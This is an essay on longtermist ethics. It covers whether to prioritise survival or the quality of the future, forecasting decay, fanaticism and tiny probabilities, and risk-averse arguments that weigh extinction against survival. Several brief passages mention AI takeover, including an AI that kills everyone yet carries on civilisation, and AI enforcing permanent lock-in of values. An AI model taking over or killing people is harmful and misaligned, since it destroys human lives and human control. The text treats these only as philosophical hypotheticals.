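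In the comments on *Against Maxipok*, an online summary of the paper, one reader argues that people who want to do whatever is right would pool their evidence and reach similar beliefs. That might make their futures similar, but only if most people in power have this motive.

Another defence is that value has an upper limit, so that any large and happy civilisation comes close to it. The limit would have to be low enough for most surviving civilisations to approach, but high enough that we are not already near it. If alien welfare counts towards the same limit, humanity can change the total only slightly, and over so small a range each extra happy life adds almost as much value as the last.

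Suffering is a bigger problem for this defence, because badness doesn't seem to have a limit. A hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. Suppose one happy solar system comes close to the upper limit on good, while suffering could fill all 10²² star systems within reach. Even a 1-in-10²² chance of the worst outcome could then outweigh all the good, making extinction better than survival. The same reader doubts that hells on this scale are likely, because people with terrible lives could kill themselves. But whoever controlled a digital mind could prevent it from ending its own life.

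The last defence is that the best use of resources produces far more value than almost any other likely use. If so, a civilisation that found it would have an enormously good future, and every other future would be close to worthless by comparison. In one survey, over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second. But sensations such as brightness and loudness grow only with the logarithm of the stimulus.

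MacAskill and Assadi also suggest a thought experiment in which you choose between ten years as good as the best moments of your life and three days of the best possible experience followed by nearly ten years of neutral existence. If the best possible experience were many thousands of times better than your best moments, the three days would be worth more, but it is hard to believe they would be. MacAskill and Assadi stay agnostic because people may be unable to imagine such experiences.

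Different groups may control different parts of space, so the future could be partly good even if the best use of resources is vastly better than the rest. If the groups that found the best use held 30% of the resources, the future would be worth about 30% of the maximum. Anyone who slightly increased those groups' share would slightly improve the future without preventing a catastrophe.

The reader who defended convergence also points out that a division among very many groups could support Dichotomy. Suppose a million equal groups each have an independent 10% chance of using their share well. The total share used well will almost certainly be within 0.1 percentage points of 10%, so all surviving futures will be about equally good. But Dichotomy also requires that nobody can raise each group's chance, since raising it to 11% would make the future a tenth better.

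Another commenter objects that showing that a rule of thumb sometimes fails doesn't refute it, and that critics need to offer a rule that works better in practice. This commenter thinks most permanent changes that could lead us away from the best futures would destroy more than 90% of the future's value. Such changes would count as existential catastrophes, so following Maxipok would already mean trying to prevent them. On this view, a permanent loss of only 5%, as in the world-government example, would be unusual. According to a further comment, rival countries might agree not to end the world but are much less likely to agree on which values to make permanent.

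Given these replies, Maxipok could still guide many decisions. But the replies don't show that nothing else matters. Showing that would require much more confidence in Dichotomy than any of the three defences provides.

### Two points or seventy-two

*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), a series of essays partly written with Moorhouse, compares the two aims using the earlier example, in which we have an 80% chance of survival and, if we survive, a future 10% as good as the best feasible one. If the best feasible future is worth 100 points, the expected value is 8. Guaranteeing survival would raise it to 10, a gain of 2. Guaranteeing the best feasible future if we survive would raise it to 80, a gain of 72.

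The first two rows of the table use MacAskill's figures. The others show what happens if surviving futures are better than he expects.

| Chance of survival | Quality if we survive | Gain from certain survival | Gain from the best quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2 | 72 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 | 90.25 |
| 80% | 50% | 10 | 40 |
| 80% | 90% | 18 | 8 |

Comparing small steps is more useful because nobody can solve either problem completely. In the first row, one more percentage point of quality adds 0.8 points, while one more percentage point of survival adds 0.1. This eight-to-one ratio doesn't account for which step is easier to take.

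The gains also depend on each other. Solving both problems would add 92 points, while the gains from solving each one alone sum to 74. If people had already secured the best quality, guaranteeing survival would add 20 points instead of 2.

MacAskill credits the economist Philip Trammell with pointing out that prevention saves worlds that come close to destroying themselves. Such worlds are probably badly coordinated, so their futures may be worse than average. If their futures are half as good as others, guaranteeing survival adds only 1 point.

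Most people already want to avoid dying in a catastrophe, while few think about how to use other star systems. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), MacAskill notes that the US government values preventing one death at roughly $10 million. At that rate, Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion for a 0.1-percentage-point cut in the risk of a catastrophe that kills them all. Other participants object that officials designed the figure for much smaller risks. MacAskill doesn't expect anyone to spend that much, but he thinks governments will do more about such risks as the evidence for them grows.

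### Why the best futures may be a narrow target

MacAskill's case depends on the claim that futures in which humanity survives usually fall far short of the best. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a single mistake could lose most of the value, even if everyone is rich and free. For example, people might fill the universe with blissful minds that have no friendships or achievements, which would lose most of the value if those things matter as well as pleasure. Devoting everything to friendship and achievement would be the opposite mistake if only pleasure matters. A society might also ban the most valuable experiences because they seemed unnatural, or create countless copies of one excellent life when variety was important.

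Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with a model that multiplies several factors together, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. Each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five independent factors, the average value of a future is

**0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03.**

A future at the 75th percentile scores only about 0.034, while one at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48. If the 99.9th-percentile future counts as the best feasible one, the average future is about 7% as good.

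The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The factors may be correlated, since a wise society might do well on all of them and a foolish one badly. If the five factors always had the same value, the average future would be about 17% as good as the best, and the chance of getting at least half of the best feasible value would rise from about 1.5% to 13%. If the factors added up instead of multiplying, the average future would be at least half as good as the best. The model shows how a low figure could arise, but it isn't evidence that the true figure is low.

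On views where value grows in proportion to the resources people use well, even a perfect civilisation must also spread extremely far to achieve most of the possible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that people could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so on these views an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of what was possible.

### Convergence and trade

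A narrow target can still be easy to hit if people aim at it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* therefore examines whether people with power would discover what is good and want to bring it about.

People now agree that health and wealth are valuable partly because they help with almost any goal. A society with plenty of both would have to decide what to use them for, and people may disagree about that. Similarly, two people who walk ten metres from the same place in different directions will still be close together, but after a hundred miles they could be very far apart.

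Advanced AI could correct people's factual and logical mistakes, but people might choose AI advisers who share their outlook, as politicians often do with human advisers, or ignore advice that conflicts with what they want. Wealth hasn't made people overwhelmingly generous so far. The world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, but they give away about $50 billion.

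Forethought also argues that convergence is unlikely whether or not there are objective moral truths. If such truths exist, they may be so strange that people who learn them won't want to act on them. If they don't exist, people with different starting values have little reason to end up agreeing. Even two people who care only about pleasure could disagree about which experiences are best. These arguments are a good reason not to rely on convergence, though they don't show how unlikely it is.

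Trade might lead to a good future even if people's values don't converge. Suppose one group wants a pleasant society much like ours and another wants as much happiness as possible. The first could take the Milky Way and the second every other galaxy, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Forethought considers trade the most likely route to a future with most of the achievable value. But trade works best when groups want different things, because two groups that each want every galaxy have much less to offer each other. A dictator might not need to bargain, and the threats described earlier could destroy much of what trade gains.

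### Would an improvement last?

Tremlett's symposium was part of a week of debate on this choice in March 2025. There, Mogensen objected that extinction is permanent, while changes in values and institutions may fade. Improving them would then affect the distant future only if the improvements were soon locked in. A lock-in is an event after which certain values, institutions or holders of power are effectively permanent.

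MacAskill thinks lock-in this century is considerably more likely than extinction. Mogensen's first reaction was that extinction is at least as likely, though he said he had not thought about it much.

MacAskill and Assadi describe two ways political arrangements could last indefinitely. Advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because it could copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places and check its goals against the original ones. Space settlement could make the first division of territory permanent if the distances between stars made each star system much easier to defend than to attack.

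Earlier events could influence who is in charge when lock-in happens. A dictator who held power for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and by then might have AI capable of making the regime permanent.

A comment on *Against Maxipok* questions whether even AI could keep values fixed. It would keep learning, and new evidence might change how it understood the concepts its values depend on. Random behaviour might also give people a chance to escape. Nobody has tested an institution over such long periods, so estimates of how long one would last are largely guesswork.

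An improvement can be worth making even if it might not last. In MacAskill's example, raising the quality of the future by one percentage point is worth eight times as much as raising the chance of survival by one point, so the two would be equally valuable if the improvement in quality had a one-in-eight chance of lasting. Survival needs to last as well, since preventing extinction this century achieves much less if humanity dies out in the next.

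Even if extinction alone had permanent effects, Maxipok would be the wrong rule, because people should then maximise the chance that some civilisation of human origin survives. MacAskill and Assadi note that this would give little reason to prevent an AI takeover, since the AI could carry on such a civilisation even if it killed everyone.

### Can anyone improve the distant future?

MacAskill thinks the best objection to his case is that nobody may be able to improve the distant future. Michael Dickens had raised the same problem in *"Disappointing Futures" Might Be As Important As Existential Risks* (2020). In a disappointing future, civilisation avoids extinction, collapse and dystopia but never achieves its potential. For example, it might stay on Earth, with people somewhat happier than today and wild animals still suffering.

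Dickens surveyed 12 people from an effective altruism group on Facebook. On average, they gave a 39% chance of a disappointing future and a 19% chance that humanity would achieve its potential, which leaves 42% for existential catastrophe. The sample was small and the answers varied widely. Dickens thought that disappointing futures mattered about as much as existential risks, to within a factor of ten, but gave only a one-in-three chance that extra work on disappointing futures would do more good than extra work on existential risks.

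If future people who want an excellent future can't achieve it, why should we expect to achieve it for them? Dickens replies that civilisation may become harder to steer as it grows, or that we may live at an unusually influential time. If neither is true, it might be better to invest money for later altruists to spend.

The proposals so far mostly concern decisions that could become permanent. MacAskill and Assadi suggest a temporary ban on claiming territory in space, and treaties that expire unless countries renew them. They also want to prevent any one country or company from dominating the institutions that govern advanced AI. It is uncertain whether governments would agree to such limits, and keep to them when doing so went against their interests.

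MacAskill argues that work on AI takeover and engineered pathogens also looked hopeless a decade ago, and that dozens of organisations now do it well. That is encouraging, but people more easily remember the fields that succeeded than those that never became useful. Growth in the number of organisations doesn't show how much they have reduced the risk.

Another worry is that today's reformers will impose their own mistakes on everyone who comes later. Tremlett (2025, *Discussion Thread*) points out that futures he would have accepted a century ago would probably seem bad to him now. Tyler John, an AI researcher and philanthropic adviser, goes further and describes trajectory changes as long-term power grabs by people with particular values, though he calls this view cynical and oversimplified.

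MacAskill proposes aiming for viatopia, his term for a state from which society can guide itself towards the best futures, whatever they turn out to be. In viatopia, existential risk would be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions after careful reflection. Society could pursue this state without first deciding which future is best, but people would still have to agree on what counts as careful reflection and who takes part in it.

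The case for improving the future doesn't depend on reaching an ideal one. In MacAskill's example, raising the future's quality from 10% to 15% would add 4 points of expected value, twice as much as guaranteeing survival. This responds to a reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* who asks why anyone should aim for an ideal future that they will probably miss, when they could aim for a better one that is easier to reach.

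### What "10% as good" means

Moorhouse and MacAskill define how good a future is by comparing it with gambles between the best feasible future and extinction. A future is 10% as good as the best feasible one if having it for certain is exactly as good as a 10% chance of the best and a 90% chance of extinction.

Many people would find that hard to accept for the common-sense utopia described earlier, in which a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy and free lives. They would surely choose it over a gamble with a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the best feasible future. If they are right, it is worth more than 10% of the best feasible future, perhaps much more. MacAskill shares the intuition, and said in the symposium that it seemed problematic to choose a 10% chance of a utopia twenty times the size over a guarantee of the smaller one. But he also sees serious problems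 with views on which value levels off, and has no theory he is happy with.

The 36-to-1 comparison therefore depends largely on rejecting a strong intuition. If wonderful but modest futures are worth 90% of the maximum, and survival would probably lead to one, then the last row of the earlier table applies and survival is the larger problem. On some moral views, certain outcomes can't be compared at all, so there is no single scale for the calculation.

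Small percentages can also be misleading. Moorhouse warns in the discussion thread that a future worth only 0.001% as much as the best one might sound barren, even though it could be far better than anything in history.

### Can survival and quality be separated?

The EA Forum's Existential Choices Debate Week ran from 17 to 23 March 2025. Participants considered whether extra effort would do more good by reducing the chance that Earth-originating intelligent life goes extinct or by increasing the value of futures in which it survives.

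MacAskill pointed out that an AI takeover would not count as extinction if the AI built its own civilisation, so most work on AI safety counted as improving the future. Moorhouse put the chance of extinction in this sense at well below 1% this century. MacAskill suggested a 1% to 5% chance of passing a point after which intelligent life would never recover. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thought that AI successors probably wouldn't count as life that matters morally, and put the risk at about 90% without a moratorium.

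Participants were therefore not always voting on the same thing. At least one deliberately ignored the definition. Tremlett later said that a takeover by AI systems with no moral value should count as extinction, but Cotton-Barratt replied that people would then disagree about which cases qualified.

Several of those who favoured preventing extinction said they saw little chance of improving the distant future. Derek Shiller favoured improving it because almost everyone has a reason to worry about extinction, while few people are planning for a world transformed by AI.

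Cotton-Barratt and others doubted that the question would change what anyone did, since much of the work serves both aims. Preventing an AI takeover could save people's lives and also keep the future from being worthless. Preventing a disaster that humanity would survive might improve the future, because such a disaster could make the survivors less cooperative or less generous.

Some decisions affect survival and the quality of the future differently. Rules about the rights of digital minds or the ownership of other star systems might greatly change how good the future is but hardly change the chance of extinction. A world government could improve one and damage the other. For anyone who suspects that the future will be worse than nothing, improving it would do good but merely securing survival would not.

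## Very small probabilities and aversion to risk

Whether people try to secure survival or to improve the future, one person or organisation can usually change the chances only very slightly. The standard reason for trying anyway is that so much is at stake. In its plainest form, the argument is Bostrom's calculation, described earlier, for a cut in existential risk of one-millionth of a percentage point:

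**10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives.**

A donor can make the same calculation. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, imagines a gift that would buy malaria nets and have a 90% chance of saving ten children, each of whom would live another 70 years. Its expected value is 630 years of life. The same gift, if spent on preventing extinction, might lower the probability of extinction by only one in a million billion. With 9 × 10¹⁸ years of life at stake, its expected value would be 9,000 years.

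The argument has five premises:

1. If humanity avoids a catastrophe now, a vast number of people will live in the future.
2. Their lives will be good on average, and each good life adds the same value however many there are.
3. People can predict which actions will lower the risk, and the benefit will last.
4. A tiny chance of a vast gain can be worth more than a large gain that is certain.
5. We should be neutral about risk, so bad outcomes count only in proportion to their badness and their probability.

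Someone can accept the first two premises and still reject any of the others.

### Does our influence last?

Forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they reach, and nobody has good data on forecasts of more than a century. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney examines whether this undermines longtermism, the view that what we ought to do now depends mainly on effects in the far future.

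Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. Work on preventing existential catastrophe would slightly raise the chance that a civilisation still exists in a thousand years. To estimate this increase, Tarsney supposes that humanity could raise the chance by one percentage point if everyone worked on nothing else for the thousand years. Since $1 million buys about two-trillionths of that labour, it would raise the chance by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. Tarsney considers this figure far too pessimistic and chose it to make the test hard.

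Even if the money does save civilisation, later events can cancel the benefit. Another catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the money saved. Or if humanity had died out, a new species might have built a civilisation anyway. After either kind of event, the state of the world no longer depends on what we did. If such events happen at an average rate of *r* per year, the chance that our influence lasts for *t* years is

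**e^(−*rt*).**

This can shrink the estimates a great deal. Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives are spread over a billion years. If a cancelling event happens once in a million years on average, the expected number of lives that depend on us falls to about 10¹³, so the same cut in risk is worth 100,000 lives instead of 100 million.

In the first of Tarsney's two scenarios, people never settle other stars, and life on Earth continues to produce about six billion years of healthy life annually. The $1 million then adds roughly

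**2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6 × 10⁹ ÷ *r***

years of healthy life. This exceeds 10,000 only if *r* is below about 0.000000012, or one cancelling event in more than 80 million years.

In the second scenario, people start settling other stars in a thousand years and spread at a tenth of the speed of light, with 300 million people around each star. The settled volume grows with the cube of time, so later years matter far more. Preventing catastrophe is the better choice if *r* is below 0.000135, or about one event in 7,400 years. Small differences in *r* change the benefit enormously. The $1 million adds about 33,000 years of healthy life if *r* is 1 in 10,000, and about 330 million if *r* is 1 in 100,000. Even with the lower *r*, nearly all the benefit comes within the next one to two million years, so the result hardly depends on what happens in a billion years.

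If Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 risk held for every century, *r* would be about 0.0018, which is more than thirteen times too high even with space settlement. With these cautious figures, the argument still works only if the danger passes. But with less cautious figures, where $1 million could cut the risk by one in ten billion and the Solar System eventually held a hundred times as much welfare as today, preventing catastrophe would be the better choice for any *r* below 0.006, even if nobody ever reached another star.

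Tarsney argues that we should not rely on a single best guess. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that people will settle the stars, and if they do, a one-in-a-thousand chance that *r* is no more than one in a million. The probability of both is one in a million, but this possibility adds 474,000 years of healthy life to the expected value, 47 times what public health programmes would achieve.

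The probabilities in such calculations depend largely on judgment. One reviewer of the paper suggested that very fast space travel, and stars that power vast numbers of digital minds, might each have a probability as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney thinks that is overconfident but admits that the evidence doesn't settle it.

The model also assumes that the money makes survival more likely. If a project is 50.5% likely to help and 49.5% likely to do equal harm, its expected benefit is a hundredth of what it would be if it were certain to help. Tarsney's low estimate easily allows for that kind of error, but not for projects that are more likely to do harm than good, such as research that teaches people how to build the weapons it was meant to guard against.

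Reforms of institutions or values may not last, and Tarsney adds that if they fail, someone else may achieve the same thing later. Both possibilities make *r* higher than it is for work on survival.

### Tiny chances of vast gains

Tarsney is uneasy about how the case for preventing catastrophe succeeds, because it may depend on a combination of assumptions with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. Many people think it is fanatical to let such remote possibilities decide what we do. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, gives a precise definition. Fanaticism is the claim that for any probability *ε* above zero, however tiny, and any amount of value *v*, there is some finite amount *V* such that

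**a chance *ε* of *V*, and otherwise nothing, is better than *v* for certain.**

Expected value theory implies this if value has no upper limit, since *V* only has to be greater than *v*/*ε*.

In Wilkinson's main example, you have $2,000 to give away. You can save one person from malaria for certain, or fund research into running minds on positronium, a form of matter that may be common in the distant future. The chance that your gift makes the research succeed might be 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, but success would create infinitely many blissful lives. Expected value theory favours the research, and would do so even if the alternative were saving a billion people.

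Most people find this absurd, but *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows how hard it is to avoid. Suppose you are dying and have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives you ten years with a probability of 99.9%. You accept, and he makes another offer. Each new ticket multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance of getting them by only 0.1%, so each exchange seems well worth making. After 50,000 exchanges, you hold a ticket with less than one chance in 10²¹ of giving you 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ happy years.

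Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value gambles must have one of three unattractive features. On a reckless theory, it is better to give up something certain, however good, for even a tiny chance of something vast enough. On a timid theory, there is a point at which no increase in the reward, however great, makes up for a tiny fall in its probability. The only way to avoid both is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

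Reckless theories have other problems. They rank any chance of an infinite reward, however small, above any finite reward, so speculation about infinity could determine everything we do. They also have trouble with games that have no maximum prize, such as the St Petersburg game, in which you toss a coin until it lands heads and win 2ⁿ if that takes *n* tosses. Each possible prize adds 2ⁿ × 1/2ⁿ = 1 to the expected value, and there are infinitely many possible prizes, so the expected value is infinite. Any prize you actually win is finite, so under a reckless theory you should always give it up for another turn.

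The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel instead argues in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) that if formal decision theory leads to paradox when values are huge, we can do without it, as people have for almost all of history. This is a reasonable response to the devil's offers, which nobody will ever face, but it is less helpful to a donor who still has to choose between malaria nets and work on existential risk.

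### The cost of ignoring small chances

Wilkinson argues that rejecting fanaticism is worse than accepting it. Our discomfort with fanaticism may be a poor guide, because people are bad at judging small probabilities. He cites evidence that jurors are as likely to convict when a fingerprint match has a 1 in 100 chance of being false as when the chance is 1 in a million.

The simplest way to reject fanaticism is to ignore every probability below some cut-off, such as one in a billion. A chance just below the cut-off would then be ignored, even though an almost identical chance just above it would count in full. Wilkinson regards this sort of sensitivity to tiny differences as absurd.

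A cut-off would also prevent people from achieving together what none could achieve alone. On Tarsney's assumptions, humanity's whole effort could raise the chance of survival by a percentage point, but each $1 million adds only 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ to that chance. If every donor ignored chances that small, nobody would contribute and the percentage point would be lost.

Governments rarely face this problem, because they can change the probabilities by much more. The 10% cut in this century's risk discussed earlier would raise the chance of survival by 1 in 60, which is too large to ignore. But the claim that survival has astronomical value may still depend on a remote possibility, such as a galaxy full of digital minds. Someone who ignored that possibility could still support the programme for the sake of people alive today and in the next few centuries.

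Tarsney has also developed a rule that sometimes permits people to ignore small probabilities. How small they must be depends partly on how uncertain people are about the value of everything else in the universe. He thinks this uncertainty is probably great enough that even people who reject fanaticism must put preventing catastrophe first when it has the higher expected value, though other reasonable estimates support the opposite conclusion.

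### If utility has a limit

Another way to avoid fanaticism is to distinguish an outcome's value from its utility, which measures how strongly someone prefers it. Utility could keep rising with value, but ever more slowly and towards a limit. Then no reward, however large, would make up for a small enough probability. Mogensen points out a separate reason to accept such a limit, which is that natural extensions of the standard axioms of decision theory require one if gambles can have infinitely many possible outcomes.

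For example, suppose the utility of a history that contains *N* good lives is

***N*/(*N* + 10¹²).**

If we count no other lives, 10¹⁶ future lives have a utility of 0.9999, so a 10⁻⁸ chance of them has an expected utility of about 10⁻⁸, the same as saving 10,000 people for certain. The cut in risk is therefore worth 10,000 lives instead of 100 million, and it would be worth hardly any more with 10⁵⁴ possible future lives. That may still be excellent value if the measure is cheap, so a limit on utility weakens the argument for preventing extinction but doesn't necessarily defeat it.

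The difficulty is that the answer now depends on lives we can't affect. If 100 trillion good lives exist on distant planets, the formula counts any lives we add after those 100 trillion. Small and vast gains both then add less utility than before, but the small gain loses a larger share of its utility. The same cut in risk becomes worth about a million lives, although the cut and its effects haven't changed.

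Wilkinson supports this objection with an example. If we reject fanaticism, which charity is better today could depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt, so donors might need to consult an Egyptologist. Wilkinson also argues that people who reject fanaticism must sometimes refuse to rank two gambles the way they know they would if they learned more. Other philosophers have challenged the argument from Egypt, and *Egyptology and Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2023) defends its premises against them.

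Mogensen considers a utility curve that is bounded above and below and steepest where the world as a whole is neither good nor bad. On this view, someone who thinks the universe is already full of happiness should be cautious about risks to total welfare, while someone who thinks it is full of misery should be willing to gamble, because utility can't fall much further but could rise a lot. Two people with identical beliefs about humanity's future could therefore disagree about whether survival is a good gamble because they disagree about life in other galaxies. If the curve bends slowly enough, it is nearly straight over any difference that even humanity's whole future could make, and the result is almost the same as maximising expected value.

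Suffering is the harder case here, as it was for the upper limit on value, and Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical that there is a limit to how bad things can be.

### Caution about the worst outcomes

A person can also avoid gambles because they give the worst outcomes more weight than expected value does. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, gives the example of Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species she sees. She is sure to see 49 new species at one nature reserve, while at another she has a 50% chance of seeing 100 and otherwise will see none. The second reserve has the higher expected value, at 50 species, but it seems rational for her to choose the first. Her caution can't come from each extra species mattering less to her, which is how economists often explain such choices.

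The philosopher Lara Buchak has proposed a rule that permits this choice. List the possible outcomes from worst to best, with values *v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃ and so on. Start with the worst value. Then add each improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of doing at least that well:

**risk-weighted value = *v*₁ + *R*(*p*₂)(*v*₂ − *v*₁) + *R*(*p*₃)(*v*₃ − *v*₂) + …**

Here *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the probabilities of getting at least *v*₂ and at least *v*₃, and *R* is a function that describes the person's attitude to risk. If *R*(*p*) = *p*, the result is the ordinary expected value. If *R*(*p*) = *p*², uncertain improvements count for less. The second reserve is then worth 0 + 0.5² × 100 = 25 species to Sheila, so she should choose the first.

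Pettigrew applies the rule to human survival, using the simplified set of futures in the table. One unit of value is a year of extraordinarily happy life, and the long futures have ten billion people alive for a billion years.

| Future | Probability if humanity survives | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Long and miserable | 10⁻⁷ | −10¹⁹ |
| Long and happy | 10⁻⁵ | 10¹⁹ |
| Mediocre, or happy but much shorter | Almost 1 | 10¹¹ |
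| Early extinction | – | 10⁴ |

The expected value of survival is

**−10¹² + 10¹⁴ + 10¹¹ ≈ 10¹⁴,**

which is far more than the 10⁴ from early extinction. But if we square the probabilities, as Buchak's rule permits, the value of survival becomes

**−10¹⁹ + (1 − 10⁻⁷)² × (10¹⁹ + 10¹¹) + (10⁻⁵)² × (10¹⁹ − 10¹¹) ≈ −1.9 × 10¹².**

Extinction now ranks higher, even though the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one.

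The next table shows why. It replaces the square with other exponents and gives the weight that each extreme future receives.

| Exponent | Weight of the miserable future | Weight of the happy future | Value of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁵ | 9.9 × 10¹³ |
| 1.2 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ | 8.9 × 10¹² |
| 1.38 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | Close to 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ | −1.1 × 10¹² |
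| 2 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻¹⁰ | −1.9 × 10¹² |

Squaring doubles the weight of the miserable future but divides the weight of the happy one by 100,000. The ranking changes at an exponent of about 1.38, which represents fairly mild caution. Someone with an exponent of 1.5 would take 36 birds for certain over a 50% chance of 100.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the happy future is very unlikely. Suppose instead that its probability is 10% and that of the miserable future is 0.1%, keeping the ratio between them at a hundred to one. Squaring the probabilities then gives survival a value of about 8 × 10¹⁶, and extinction ranks higher only if the exponent is above about 2.6. Anyone who thinks a very good future is reasonably likely can be quite cautious and still favour survival.

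Pettigrew finds that, at an exponent of 1.5, raising the chance of extinction this century from 1 in 100 to 1 in 6 doesn't change his conclusion. But if art, science and other achievements make the happy future more than 2.5 times as valuable, the ranking reverses. He doesn't recommend extinction and remains agnostic about what to conclude, though he expects many readers to take the result as a reason to reject the moral assumptions that led to it.

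### Whose attitude to risk should count?

If every reasonable attitude to risk is acceptable, Pettigrew's result applies only to people who happen to be cautious. Buchak goes further and argues that when we choose for other people and don't know their attitudes to risk, we should use the most cautious reasonable attitude, so that nobody can complain that we took too great a risk with their lives. On this view, we should be very cautious on behalf of future people, since we don't know what risks they would accept.

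Pettigrew accepts a weaker version, in which cautious people's attitudes count for more but don't decide everything. He imagines eight climbers roped together below a dangerous stretch of mountain. The leader can't consult the others but knows that five would go on and three would turn back, although all eight agree on the chances and on how bad an injury would be. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back.

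Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, explain the example differently. They argue that the leader should avoid exposing people to serious harm without their consent, whatever those people's attitudes to risk. This also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even if the surgeon doesn't know how cautious the patient generally is.

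They add that our choices can affect which attitudes future people have. Suppose you could have a child now, who would be equally likely to have a very happy life or a very unhappy one and would grow up to be cautious. Or you could wait and have a different child, who would certainly have a satisfactory life but would grow up to love risk. Whichever you do, you should have done the other, because the first child's caution counts in favour of waiting and the second child's love of risk counts in favour of taking the gamble.

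Mogensen finds a deeper problem with respecting people's attitudes to risk by working out how good a gamble is for each person, using that person's own attitude, and then adding up the results. This method can favour a gamble that is certain to produce less total welfare than another. It also can't evaluate a gamble for someone who might never exist, because that person has no level of welfare in the outcomes without them. This matters here because nearly every choice about the long-run future affects who will exist. These objections remove the main argument that everyone must be cautious, but they leave people free to be cautious if they choose.

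### Is extinction the safe option?

Pettigrew's calculation treats the value of extinction as certain and close to zero. Mogensen replies that it is uncertain too, because any animals or AI systems that outlived us might have good or bad lives. Human values are easier to predict than those of an unknown successor, so a cautious person might consider survival the safer choice.

Pettigrew had argued that including other beings would make little difference, since more of them would flourish in the happy future and more would suffer in the miserable one. This argument doesn't answer Mogensen's point about what happens after extinction.

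Mogensen adds that even if we knew that nothing would follow us on Earth, we would still be uncertain about welfare elsewhere in the universe. Under Buchak's rule, this uncertainty matters even though we can't affect what happens there. Suppose one option adds 2 units of welfare for certain, while another is equally likely to add 1 or 4. If the rule squares probabilities, the gamble is worth 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.75, so the certain 2 units are better. But suppose the rest of the world contains 0, 5 or 10 units, with probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%. If we apply the rule to the total, the certain option scores 5.4 and the gamble scores 5.57, so the gamble is better.

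Mogensen then returns to Pettigrew's futures. He supposes a 60% chance that the rest of the universe contains no welfare, a 20% chance that it contains 10²⁵ units of happiness and a 20% chance that it contains an equal amount of misery. Survival now ranks above extinction for every whole-number exponent up to 21.

This is because a happy future on Earth would now improve outcomes in which the rest of the universe is miserable, as well as those that were already good, and a cautious person gives the miserable outcomes great weight. Mogensen calls his probabilities very crude, but the conclusion doesn't depend on their being so high. If the chances of vast happiness and vast misery elsewhere were only 1% each, survival would still rank higher when we square the probabilities.

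However, this reply makes the value of survival depend on what we believe about distant life, which is one of the main objections to putting a limit on utility. Someone who thinks welfare in other galaxies is irrelevant to our choices can't use the reply to defend survival against Pettigrew's argument.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh give a simpler reason to resist the practical conclusion. People who fear a long miserable future can work directly against its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism and factory farming. Shifting probability from a miserable future to a good one is better than shifting the same amount to extinction, whatever one's attitude to risk. Attempts to end humanity could also make a miserable future more likely, because hardly anyone would agree to voluntary extinction, and violent attempts might fail and leave the survivors in a worse world.

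We may also be unsure how cautious to be. Mogensen considers the proposal that people should average the rules they find plausible, in proportion to their confidence in each. Since nobody seems to argue that we should seek out risk on behalf of future people, the average will always be somewhat cautious. But in Pettigrew's example it takes very little confidence in neutrality to favour survival. Someone who is 98% confident in squaring the probabilities and 2% confident in leaving them alone gets

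**0.98 × (−1.9 × 10¹²) + 0.02 × (9.9 × 10¹³) ≈ 10¹¹.**

The average favors survival because its value under the neutral rule is about fifty times as large as the loss under the cautious one. Beckstead and Thomas argue that this way of averaging makes anyone with the slightest confidence in a reckless theory reckless too, so people who dislike fanaticism may distrust it.

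## Gambles that offer the gain and the danger together

So far, lowering existential risk has mostly meant spending money that could have done good elsewhere. When one technology brings both the danger and the benefit, reducing the danger can mean delaying the benefit. Advanced AI might cure most diseases and make everyone rich, or it might kill everyone. If we waited until it was safer, many people alive today would die before the benefits arrived.

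### What a delay costs

In 2003 Bostrom estimated how much humanity loses by developing slowly. If the Virgo Supercluster could support 10²³ biological people at once, each second of delay in settling it costs more than ten trillion potential lives. That looks like an argument for haste, but Bostrom concluded the opposite. A delay costs a tiny part of a future that could last for billions of years, while an existential catastrophe costs nearly all of it. If value builds up steadily over a billion years, then

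**1% × 1,000,000,000 years = 10,000,000 years,**

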